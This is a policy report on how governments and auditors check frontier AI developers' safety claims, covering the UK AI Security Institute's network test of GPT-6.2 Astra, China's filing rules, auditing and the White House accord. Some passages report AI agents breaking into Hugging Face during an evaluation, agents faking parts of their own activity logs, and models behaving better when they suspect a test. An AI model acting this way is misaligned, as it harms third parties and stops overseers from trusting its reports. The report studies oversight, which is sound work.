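### What the test added to OpenAI's rating

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity when it released the model on 17 November. Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute announced its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and concluded that they supported the Critical rating for both models. The results relate to one of OpenAI's criteria for that rating, that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end.

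Until then, the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own statements about this. The test also ran three models on the same network, which shows more clearly than a rating how far the Astra models surpassed Sol. AISI has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the test cannot be used to rank developers.

Agreement was easier to reach in this case, however, because OpenAI had already given its model its highest rating, Critical, and AISI could hardly have found it more dangerous. A government test would add more if it found a Critical ability in a model that its developer had rated lower. OpenAI also allows itself to release Critical models if their safeguards are strong enough, so the release depended on the safeguards, which this test did not address.

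AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model only four days later. OpenAI had received SecureBio's first findings 18 days before release, which left time for a repair and a second test. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The order of events does not show whether AISI's results led to those measures or OpenAI had already planned them.

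### When Washington asked developers not to share

An agreement between AISI and an American developer can also fail because of a third party. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, but had since reversed that decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, written before the companies or Trump's representatives had commented. It is unclear which models, if any, AISI did not receive before release because of the request. The GPT-6.2 Astra test began a month after the reported reversal.

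At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. He asked how Britain could reduce its dependence, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, proposed buying enough computer chips, buying them from more suppliers, and building some kinds of chips and AI in Britain.

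That plan might give Britain more bargaining power in several years, but it would not help AISI get unreleased American models soon. Narayan also said that Britain was not trying to spend large amounts of public money on its own frontier language model, so AISI will continue to test models from abroad.

A company could have ignored the request, since it was not a ban. But a developer that needs the White House's goodwill for contracts and data centres has little reason to risk losing it over a voluntary test in London. A British law compelling access would change the company's legal position, but the company would then face opposite demands from two governments.

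### What the Commons committee wants

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened an inquiry into AI safety in October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

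The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator". The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI gets a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's system. The table shows how five of them apply to the Astra test.

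| Gap | In the case of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain a model | OpenAI chose to give AISI access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI's network test supported the claim about the model's ability, but did not cover the safeguards |
| No safety evidence required before release | OpenAI published its system card on the day of release |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI could have advised against the release but not prevented it |
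| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The problem did not arise, because OpenAI kept the weights |

Although the Astra test went smoothly, much of it depended on OpenAI. Each power would also be weaker without the others. If AISI could demand a model but nobody could delay its release, a company could hand the model over the evening before launch. Ministers who could halt a release but had no right to see the evidence would have to rely on the developer's account when deciding whether to do so.

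The committee believes that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. A first step would be to define those risks, and the lack of a definition is the first gap on the committee's list. Without one, AISI can report that a model took over a network in all 12 runs, but officials have no rule for deciding whether that makes the model too dangerous to release.

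Its broader proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This differs from approval because the company still decides when to release a model and answers for the consequences afterwards. The duty may deter carelessness in a company with a lot to lose, but it is less useful against harm too large for any company to pay for. The possibility of such harm is the usual argument for checking models before release.

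### Why the government resists mandatory testing

The government's language had seemed to be moving towards legislation. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the minister went further, promising in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). The government was considering how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses in connection with a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords.

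On 6 December, less than three weeks after the committee's report, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Reynolds told the BBC that a legal step that made Britain lose access to frontier models "would be counterproductive". The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so regulating them was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

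Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Under this approach, existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. This suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model, which may be dangerous before any sector uses it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights mainly about harms such as discrimination, found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them.

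The argument about access is stronger, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States, and a developer might delay a launch there to avoid a burdensome law. The committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to act together to keep humans in control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The committee also wants an international convention, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

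How likely a developer is to leave depends on what the law would require. OpenAI already gave AISI several days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a duty to do the same for each new flagship would add little burden. A power to hold back a launch for months would be a far greater burden. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU Code, which involves more than giving access before release, though the size of the European market gives them a reason to accept demands they might refuse from Britain.

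Reynolds's warning also applies to Britain's existing arrangement. The American request threatened AISI's access to unreleased models even though Britain had no testing law. Keeping testing voluntary may lower the risk that companies withhold their products from British customers, but it does not secure early access for British testers.

### Who has to file in China

A single country can require approval for its own market, as China does. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. But China has domestic developers to supply its users, so losing foreign models would harm it less than it would harm Britain.

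Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could influence what many people think or help them organise. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include general chatbots. Companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. An app built on a model that has already been through the process needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

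The provider first assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to its provincial cyberspace office, along with documents such as its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national administration, which makes the final decision. Officials also run their own tests on the models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were asking models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

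The Chinese process works as approval in practice, although the Chinese term for it means "filing". A provider waits for acceptance before it opens the service, and may have to change the model and try again.

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, an increase of about eight a week. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate few services can get close to the attention that AISI gave two OpenAI models.

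### The question sets and what they test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings, so providers have good reason to follow it. The provider prepares three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
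|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third set prevents a provider from passing the second by training its chatbot to refuse anything that mentions politics. Its questions concern subjects such as China's political system, culture, ethnic groups and geography, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The provider therefore has to train the model to distinguish permitted questions about the government from forbidden ones.

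The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The general question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk involving core socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others.

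Some of this overlaps with what safety testers elsewhere look for, such as whether a model refuses to assist terrorists. But the pass marks suit offensive or inaccurate answers better than catastrophic ones. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, though a single answer with working instructions for a biological weapon could lead to mass deaths.

The question sets also measure how a model responds, not the most it can do, so a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could pass all three. They set no threshold for cyber or biological capability and include no test like Zero Energy, in which a model works alone for hours towards a goal. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but the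 document gave no test for any of these.

Chinese officials have the power that the Commons committee wants for Britain, and they could use it to demand different tests. But they would still see only the services that a company wants to open to the public, so a company would not have to file a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

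## How reports are checked, and how accurate they have been

Officials in China and Britain test some models themselves. Officials in the European Union and California mostly read developers' reports, so how much they learn depends on whether anyone can find mistakes in those reports.

A report can mislead in several ways, and no single check finds them all. It may contain a false figure, or a true one without the conditions that produced it. It may leave out a test that went badly, or describe a procedure that staff do not follow.

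### What each check needs and what it can find

| Check | Access needed | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report against published promises | Public documents | Missing or late reports; breaches of precise promises | False figures; breaches of vague promises |
| Repeating the tests | The same version of the model, with the same questions, tools and safeguards | Wrong or unrepresentative scores; faults in safeguards | Tests that the company ran and left out |
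| Inspecting records | Test transcripts, activity logs, emails, security alerts | Omitted results; alarms that staff ignored | Anything nobody recorded |
| Interviewing staff | Time with employees, without their managers | Procedures that exist only on paper | Facts the staff do not know |
| Protecting those who speak up | A safe channel and legal protection | Problems no outsider knew to ask about | Problems nobody inside recognised |

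Anyone can compare a report with a company's promises, as the watchdog group did when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. The dates were public, so the argument was mainly about whether a version that Google called "experimental" counted as a release.

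Repeating a test takes more access and can still leave the cause of a discrepancy unclear. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, tested the version OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computation or better supporting software, or used a different set of problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for everyday use. Both figures could therefore be correct, but the first would have led customers to expect too much of the released model.

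A small difference between a company's reported score and an outside tester's may be due to chance. If a company reports 60% on 100 questions and an outside tester measures 52% on another 100 of equal difficulty, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 7 points. Chance could easily explain the 8-point gap. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

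Outsiders cannot discover unpublished tests by repeating the published ones. If a company tried five versions of a test and reported only the most reassuring, the evidence would be in its records. California's attorney general can demand such records but complains that OpenAI has provided little beyond public information and redacted messages. Records can also be false even when no employee has lied. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An auditor therefore needs logs that the model being tested cannot alter.

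Emails and interviews can show what managers knew. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 The New York Times used company emails to report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. Repeating a model test could not have uncovered this. An interviewer could also have asked the on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June and who had the authority to stop it.

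Interviews have weaknesses too, because employees forget, hold grudges or see only part of the work. They may also fear for their jobs, so legal protection for employees who speak up helps auditors who rely on interviews as well as regulators who rely on tips.

### Studies that score what companies publish

Researchers outside the companies rarely get records or interviews, so most have scored published documents instead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a ranking of how much developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examines model documentation, including system cards.

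Other studies assess what companies have promised and what they do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies had kept their 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, published an *AI Safety Index* in July 2025 that grades companies on disclosure and conduct.

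| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 developers | 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects from training data to the effects of use | Average about 40 out of 100; IBM 95; xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | 45 items of information on each, from public sources and correspondence with developers | No internal safety results for 25 agents; no outside test results for 23 |
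| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models | AI programs searched public documents and scored how complete they were | About 80% for the best developers, including xAI; under 60% for most |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries | Scores from 8% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | A rubric for the eight commitments, using public evidence | Average 52%; OpenAI highest, with 83% |
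| Future of Life Institute | 7 companies | Experts graded companies using 33 indicators in six areas | Anthropic highest, with C+ |

xAI comes last in one of these studies and near the top in another. The transparency index asks a great deal about training data, computation and how people use a model, which companies tend to keep secret. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and its programs reward a document for covering a subject. A regulator who wants to know whether xAI reports well would have to decide first which information matters. Neither score gives the answer by itself.

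Comparisons over time need similar care. The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which were new to the index, the 2025 average is still only about 46, so the newcomers explain the smaller part of the fall. It is less clear how much of the rest comes from harder questions.

The study of the White House commitments counts silence as failure, which is the opposite of the problem with a company's own report. Companies averaged only 17% on securing their models' weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security without disclosing it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. OpenAI, which ranked first, had published more evidence than the others. A year later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The score was not wrong, since the commitments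 did not directly cover containing agents during tests, but it would have been a poor guide to that danger.

Staufer and colleagues also depend on what developers make public. Many of the agents run on another company's model, so that model's system card may include some of the missing safety results. But the card is only a partial substitute, because an agent's tools and permissions create risks of their own.

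The low grades for safety frameworks partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues looked for practices such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which is common in some older industries but hard to calculate for a technology with so little accident history. But they also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, so a developer could improve a good deal by copying its competitors. The study graded the text of the frameworks and could not establish whether staff followed them.

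The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgment, because its experts had to weigh very different things, such as a company's biological tests and its treatment of whistleblowers. Another panel might weigh them differently. Using independent experts reduces the influence of the institute's own views, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators.

### How accurate the reports have been

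None of these studies measures accuracy. A company could get full marks on the transparency index by publishing 100 detailed but false answers. To estimate how often reports are wrong, researchers would have to check a random sample of claims against the company's records, and no company has publicly allowed that.

Individual cases are only partial evidence of how accurate reports have been. AISI's network test supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's early tests of the same model found a fault that OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI's announced score for o3 did not describe the product that customers later received. Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing its high place in a public ranking of chatbots. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later placed far lower.

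These cases suggest that developers omit conditions more often than they invent figures. But outsiders can repeat a benchmark much more easily than they can check a statement about internal security, so the known errors are mostly ones that outsiders can find. The most serious current allegation, in California's suit against OpenAI, concerns statements about internal security.

### The White House accord

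Six companies have promised to let auditors examine such controls from the inside. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, which have signed the EU Code, have not signed the accord.

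The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. It gives no dates, but the companies agreed on those on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The deadlines in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

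| Layer | What it should do | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
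| Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes faults | Formed by 31 December | Its size; whether it can halt a test |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December | Who qualifies; what the audit covers; when it must end |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and make sure the company deals with what they find | Companies "aim" for a meeting by 31 January | How often it meets; whether it informs anyone outside |

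Under the accord, progress reports go mainly to the board committee. They come from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external auditor. This could be useful because executives who want to launch a product would no longer be the only people to hear about a problem. The committee could also notice when the three accounts disagreed.

The alarm at OpenAI on 27 June shows how the layers might work together. Under the accord, the alarm and the rule for responding to it would be the control. The internal team would check whether alarms led staff to stop dangerous tests. The auditor could pick past alarms at random and follow each one through the records, and the committee could insist on a stricter rule. Only the control and the internal team work fast enough to stop an attack in progress, and an audit at the end of the year would have come six months too late for Hugging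 Face.

The deadlines leave little time for careful work. Companies had 28 days from the meeting to hire an auditor. They have another month to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts in early January may have no agreed standard to apply. The committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at its first meeting it may have little to look at beyond a plan. It may not meet by then, because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" for this.

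Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree on a two-year study and still have met every deadline so far. The statement also refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the accord calls for an assessment of whether controls work. Continuous monitoring might catch an agent as it escapes, while a yearly assessment would establish whether the company's own monitoring was likely to catch one.

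The public terms name the board committee as a recipient of audits. They do not name a government agency or the public, and do not guarantee that anyone outside the company will see an audit.

The terms also set no consequences for a breach. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that safety advocates distinguish between an enforceable agreement and a "morally binding" one, Trump's term for the accord. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor might face state penalties for false statements, but openly withdrawing from the accord would break no law. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague but thinks it leaves room for tougher federal rules.

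According to Duball, Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models". This is a fair argument against using inspectors without technical training, but a weaker one against using specialists, since METR and Redwood Research analysed OpenAI's agents within weeks of the break-in.

Opinions differ partly on what the accord will lead to. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. These positions are compatible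 for now. Wheeler's objection will weaken somewhat if the January standards are strict and the companies publish them.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sets the standard

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells this kind of audit, makes the most detailed criticism of the accord's third layer. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The gap is real, although Schellman would probably gain business from stricter qualifications.

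A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them. It could also limit the audit to controls on finished products. The auditor might honestly report that those controls work, and customers might take this as approval of the whole company, including research systems like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit their work to outside review.

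If a company only has to prove that it hired an auditor, it has a reason to choose the cheapest and least troublesome firm. Two people who spend two weeks reading policies may charge a small fraction of what a dozen specialists charge for three months of testing, and both teams count as external auditors under the accord. Careful firms would then lose business to careless ones. Another professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't."

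Financial auditing has the same problem, since companies pay their own auditors. American law requires an independent committee of the board to hire the auditor, restricts what else the auditor may sell to the client, and gives a separate body the power to inspect audit firms. The AI accord also has an independent committee, but its published terms do not give the committee the job of choosing the auditor. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, though it would need to know enough to choose well. Some evaluators avoid the problem by taking no fee. METR, for example, accepts free access to models but no payment for its evaluations. This arrangement depends on donors and may not be able to cover every developer.

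Even an auditor with no financial interest needs a standard to measure against. Under the December agreement, each company adopts minimum internal standards, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The companies under audit will therefore write the standards themselves, at least at first. They know the technology best, and no finished public standard exists for them to adopt. But if a standard is weak, readers may learn little about safety from even a completely accurate audit, so the auditor's report should state the standard as well as the verdict.

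The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer an alternative that Desai describes as promising. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit a business product that changes slowly, but they could miss a short-lived weakness in a frontier model, such as the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

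Checking a report also takes two kinds of expertise. Accountants and security assessors know how to trace a decision through records and tell whether a control operated. Technical evaluators know how to draw out a model's capabilities. A team without technical evaluators might confirm that a company ran all its planned tests but not notice that the tests were too easy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited examination to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labeling each audit with its level would let readers judge how far to rely on it. The accord could adopt these levels without requiring every company to pay for the highest one immediately.

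An auditor's independence also depends on who controls publication. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its text. A company may have good reasons to check for secrets, but an auditor who needs the client's permission to publish may soften a finding to get it. A contract could instead limit the company to removing specified kinds of information, and require the auditor to mark each removal. Desai thinks boards, regulators and customers should receive at least the scope, limitations and material findings of reports.

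### Models that suspect a test

Any test result is harder to interpret when the model detects signs that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before deployment indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

Company reports and government tests can both understate misbehaviour, because a model may behave better when clues in the task suggest a test. These clues can include an invented company, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed too conveniently. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as likely tests. If it treats 90% of test tasks as likely tests, testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.6% of them (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), roughly an eighth of the rate in real use. A company, an auditor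 and a government agency could all get this same low figure, so agreement between testers may be less reassuring than it looks.

A model's beliefs about whether a test is real affect some results more than others. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network, it proved it could do so, whatever it believed about the network. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the model might have held back. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence, and even bad behaviour can be ambiguous if the model thought that nothing real was at stake.

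Testers can make their tasks more realistic, compare cases in which a model expresses suspicion that it is being tested with cases in which it does not, and examine records of real use. Governments usually have fewer such records than developers do, particularly before release. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but only while the model writes its suspicions down. If it stopped writing them down, it would look more trustworthy in a report, and neither the company nor the government could tell from their absence alone whether it still had them.

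## When a report can stand in for a review

A developer's report and a government's test can contain the same error, for instance if a model behaves better in response to signs that it is being tested. But they differ in who chooses the questions and who sees the answers. A hypothetical release illustrates which evidence reaches which officials, and when.

### A release on 1 March 2027

Suppose an American company with revenue well above $500 million has signed the EU Code, takes part in every voluntary scheme, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The NSA finds that the model's cyber capabilities exceed its classified threshold. On 1 February 2027 the company gives the model to some American banks and software firms as trusted partners. On 1 March it releases the model to the public in both America and Europe.

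| Date | Filing or access | Recipient | Main contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | European Commission | Planned computation | No |
| 31 December, then every three months | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks only | No |
| 2 January 2027 | Early access for up to 30 days (voluntary) | NSA and other US agencies | The model itself | No |
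| 15 January | Hiroshima report (voluntary) | OECD | Company practices | Yes |
| 1 February | California's transparency report, on the likeliest reading | Anyone | Intended uses; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Yes |
| February | Tests by agreement (voluntary) | CAISI and AISI | The model itself | AISI publishes some results |
| 1 March | New York's report | Anyone | Much the same as California's | Yes |
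| 1 March | Model Report | AI Office | Test methods, results and samples; safeguards; reasons for accepting the risk | A summary at most |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the company may delay it | AI Office | Whatever the interim report left out | A summary at most |
| 1 September | Updated Model Report | AI Office | New results and changes in the risk | A summary at most |

The first date assumes the company settled its training plan on 1 September 2026. No rule fixes a date for CAISI's and AISI's tests. The table omits incident reports, New York's disclosure statement and the audits promised in the White House accord, because none of them follows from the release of a particular model.

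California's report is probably due a month before the public launch. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model to include making it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A bank that uses the model to search its own software for flaws is not evaluating it. The company would therefore have to publish its risk summaries when the trusted partners get access, although the federal scheme would let it keep the arrangement secret. It could redact details that would endanger security but would still have to publish a report.

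No government is sure to have both the model and the full report before 1 March. American and British officials can test the model, but the company does not have to show them its own results. The AI Office gets those results on launch day or three weeks later, but would not normally test the model. The company could close this gap by sending the American and British officials a draft of its Model Report in January.

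### What the developer can reuse

| Information | Fullest version | Where the developer can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Notice to the Commission | Model Report |
| Risk assessments and results | Model Report | One system card covering California and New York |
| Security, governance and incident procedures | The company's safety framework and internal policies | Hiroshima report; Model Report |
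| Risks from internal use | The company's own assessment | Summary for California; parts of the Model Report |
| Results of tests the developer did not choose | Report by AISI, CAISI or a private evaluator | Model Report, if the tester agrees |
| Results that depend on classified attack methods | NSA's findings | Nowhere that the public or the AI Office could read them |

The company can cut its confidential Model Report down to the public summaries that the two states require, but it could not build a Model Report from those summaries alone. The schemes also cover different subjects, and only Brussels requires the company to assess large-scale manipulation.

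Only the last row of the table strictly needs a government. SecureBio, a private evaluator, chose its own tests for GPT-6.2 Astra and found a fault OpenAI had missed. But a private firm cannot test a model against attack methods that the NSA keeps secret.

### Feeding a review, guiding it or replacing it

In China, officials use a chatbot provider's report as part of their own review. The provider tests its service against the national question sets and submits the results. Officials examine the file and put their own questions to the model. The provider's work saves them time but doesn't decide the outcome. American testers could use a developer's results the same way, to avoid repeating its work. They would do well to run a few tests before reading the report, so that the developer's assumptions don't shape all of their testing.

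Reports can also help officials decide which models to examine. In October 2026 the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that both companies had disclosed. The EU's computation notices help in the same way by identifying the models that fall under the stricter duties.

Choosing this way is risky because a developer may underestimate how dangerous its own model is. Suppose officials receive reports on 40 models and have staff to test eight. If they take the eight with the most alarming results, they will never test a dangerous model whose developer examined it badly and so reported nothing alarming. If they take the top six and choose two more at random, that model has a 2 in 34 chance of being tested, about 6%. The chance is low, but no developer could be certain of avoiding a test.

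Some laws require reports in place of stricter duties. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature passed SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as narrower and as relying on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI. Lawmakers later replaced much of its text with California's language, which contains no such ban. A court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable under the ban, but a reporting law leaves that decision to the company, which then publishes an account of it.

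The law can also treat meeting one duty as meeting another. California provides the clearest example, although both duties there involve reports, not reviews.

### California's equivalence clause

SB 53 allows a federal incident-reporting scheme to take the place of California's. The text in Counsel Stack sets out three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
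2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to comply by following the named document.
3. The developer then counts as complying with California's section on incidents, to the extent that it meets the federal standards.

The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

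A developer that chooses this route takes on a new risk, because failing to meet the federal standard becomes a violation of California's Act. If the federal deadline were ten days, for example, a developer that reported on the twelfth day would break California law despite meeting the state's ordinary 15-day limit. Under the same rule, if the office named a voluntary federal guidance document, any developer that declared its intent to follow the document would be bound by it in California.

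The clause covers only the section on incidents, so the developer in the example would still owe California its framework, its transparency report and its summaries on internal use, which come under a different section. Only federal documents qualify, so a report to the AI Office or to New York could not count. The office may also choose not to name any documents.

The office has few options. The June 2026 order has no provision for incident reporting. Senator Warner's bill would set longer deadlines than California's, so the office could hardly call them equivalent.

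### How far the Hiroshima questions match EU law

Supporters of the Hiroshima framework similarly want companies to prepare their evidence once and use it everywhere. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the framework's questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions show strong or partial alignment. The OECD published the findings on its blog that September, with a disclaimer that the article did not necessarily reflect its official views.

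The 58% applies only to the 80% of questions that have a counterpart in EU law, so about 46% of the questionnaire is strongly or partially aligned (0.80 × 0.58). About 34% covers subjects that EU law also covers, but without that degree of alignment, and 20% has no EU counterpart. The questions about using AI for climate or health probably belong to the last group, since the EU's duties for the most capable models concern risk.

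CeSIA measured how much of the questionnaire EU law covers, not what share of EU duties a Hiroshima report fulfils. The questionnaire has no field for random samples of a model's test answers, for example, and does not ask for a full justification of the risk of one particular model. A questionnaire with a single question, on a subject in the AI Act, would score 100% by CeSIA's method but give the AI Office almost no information.

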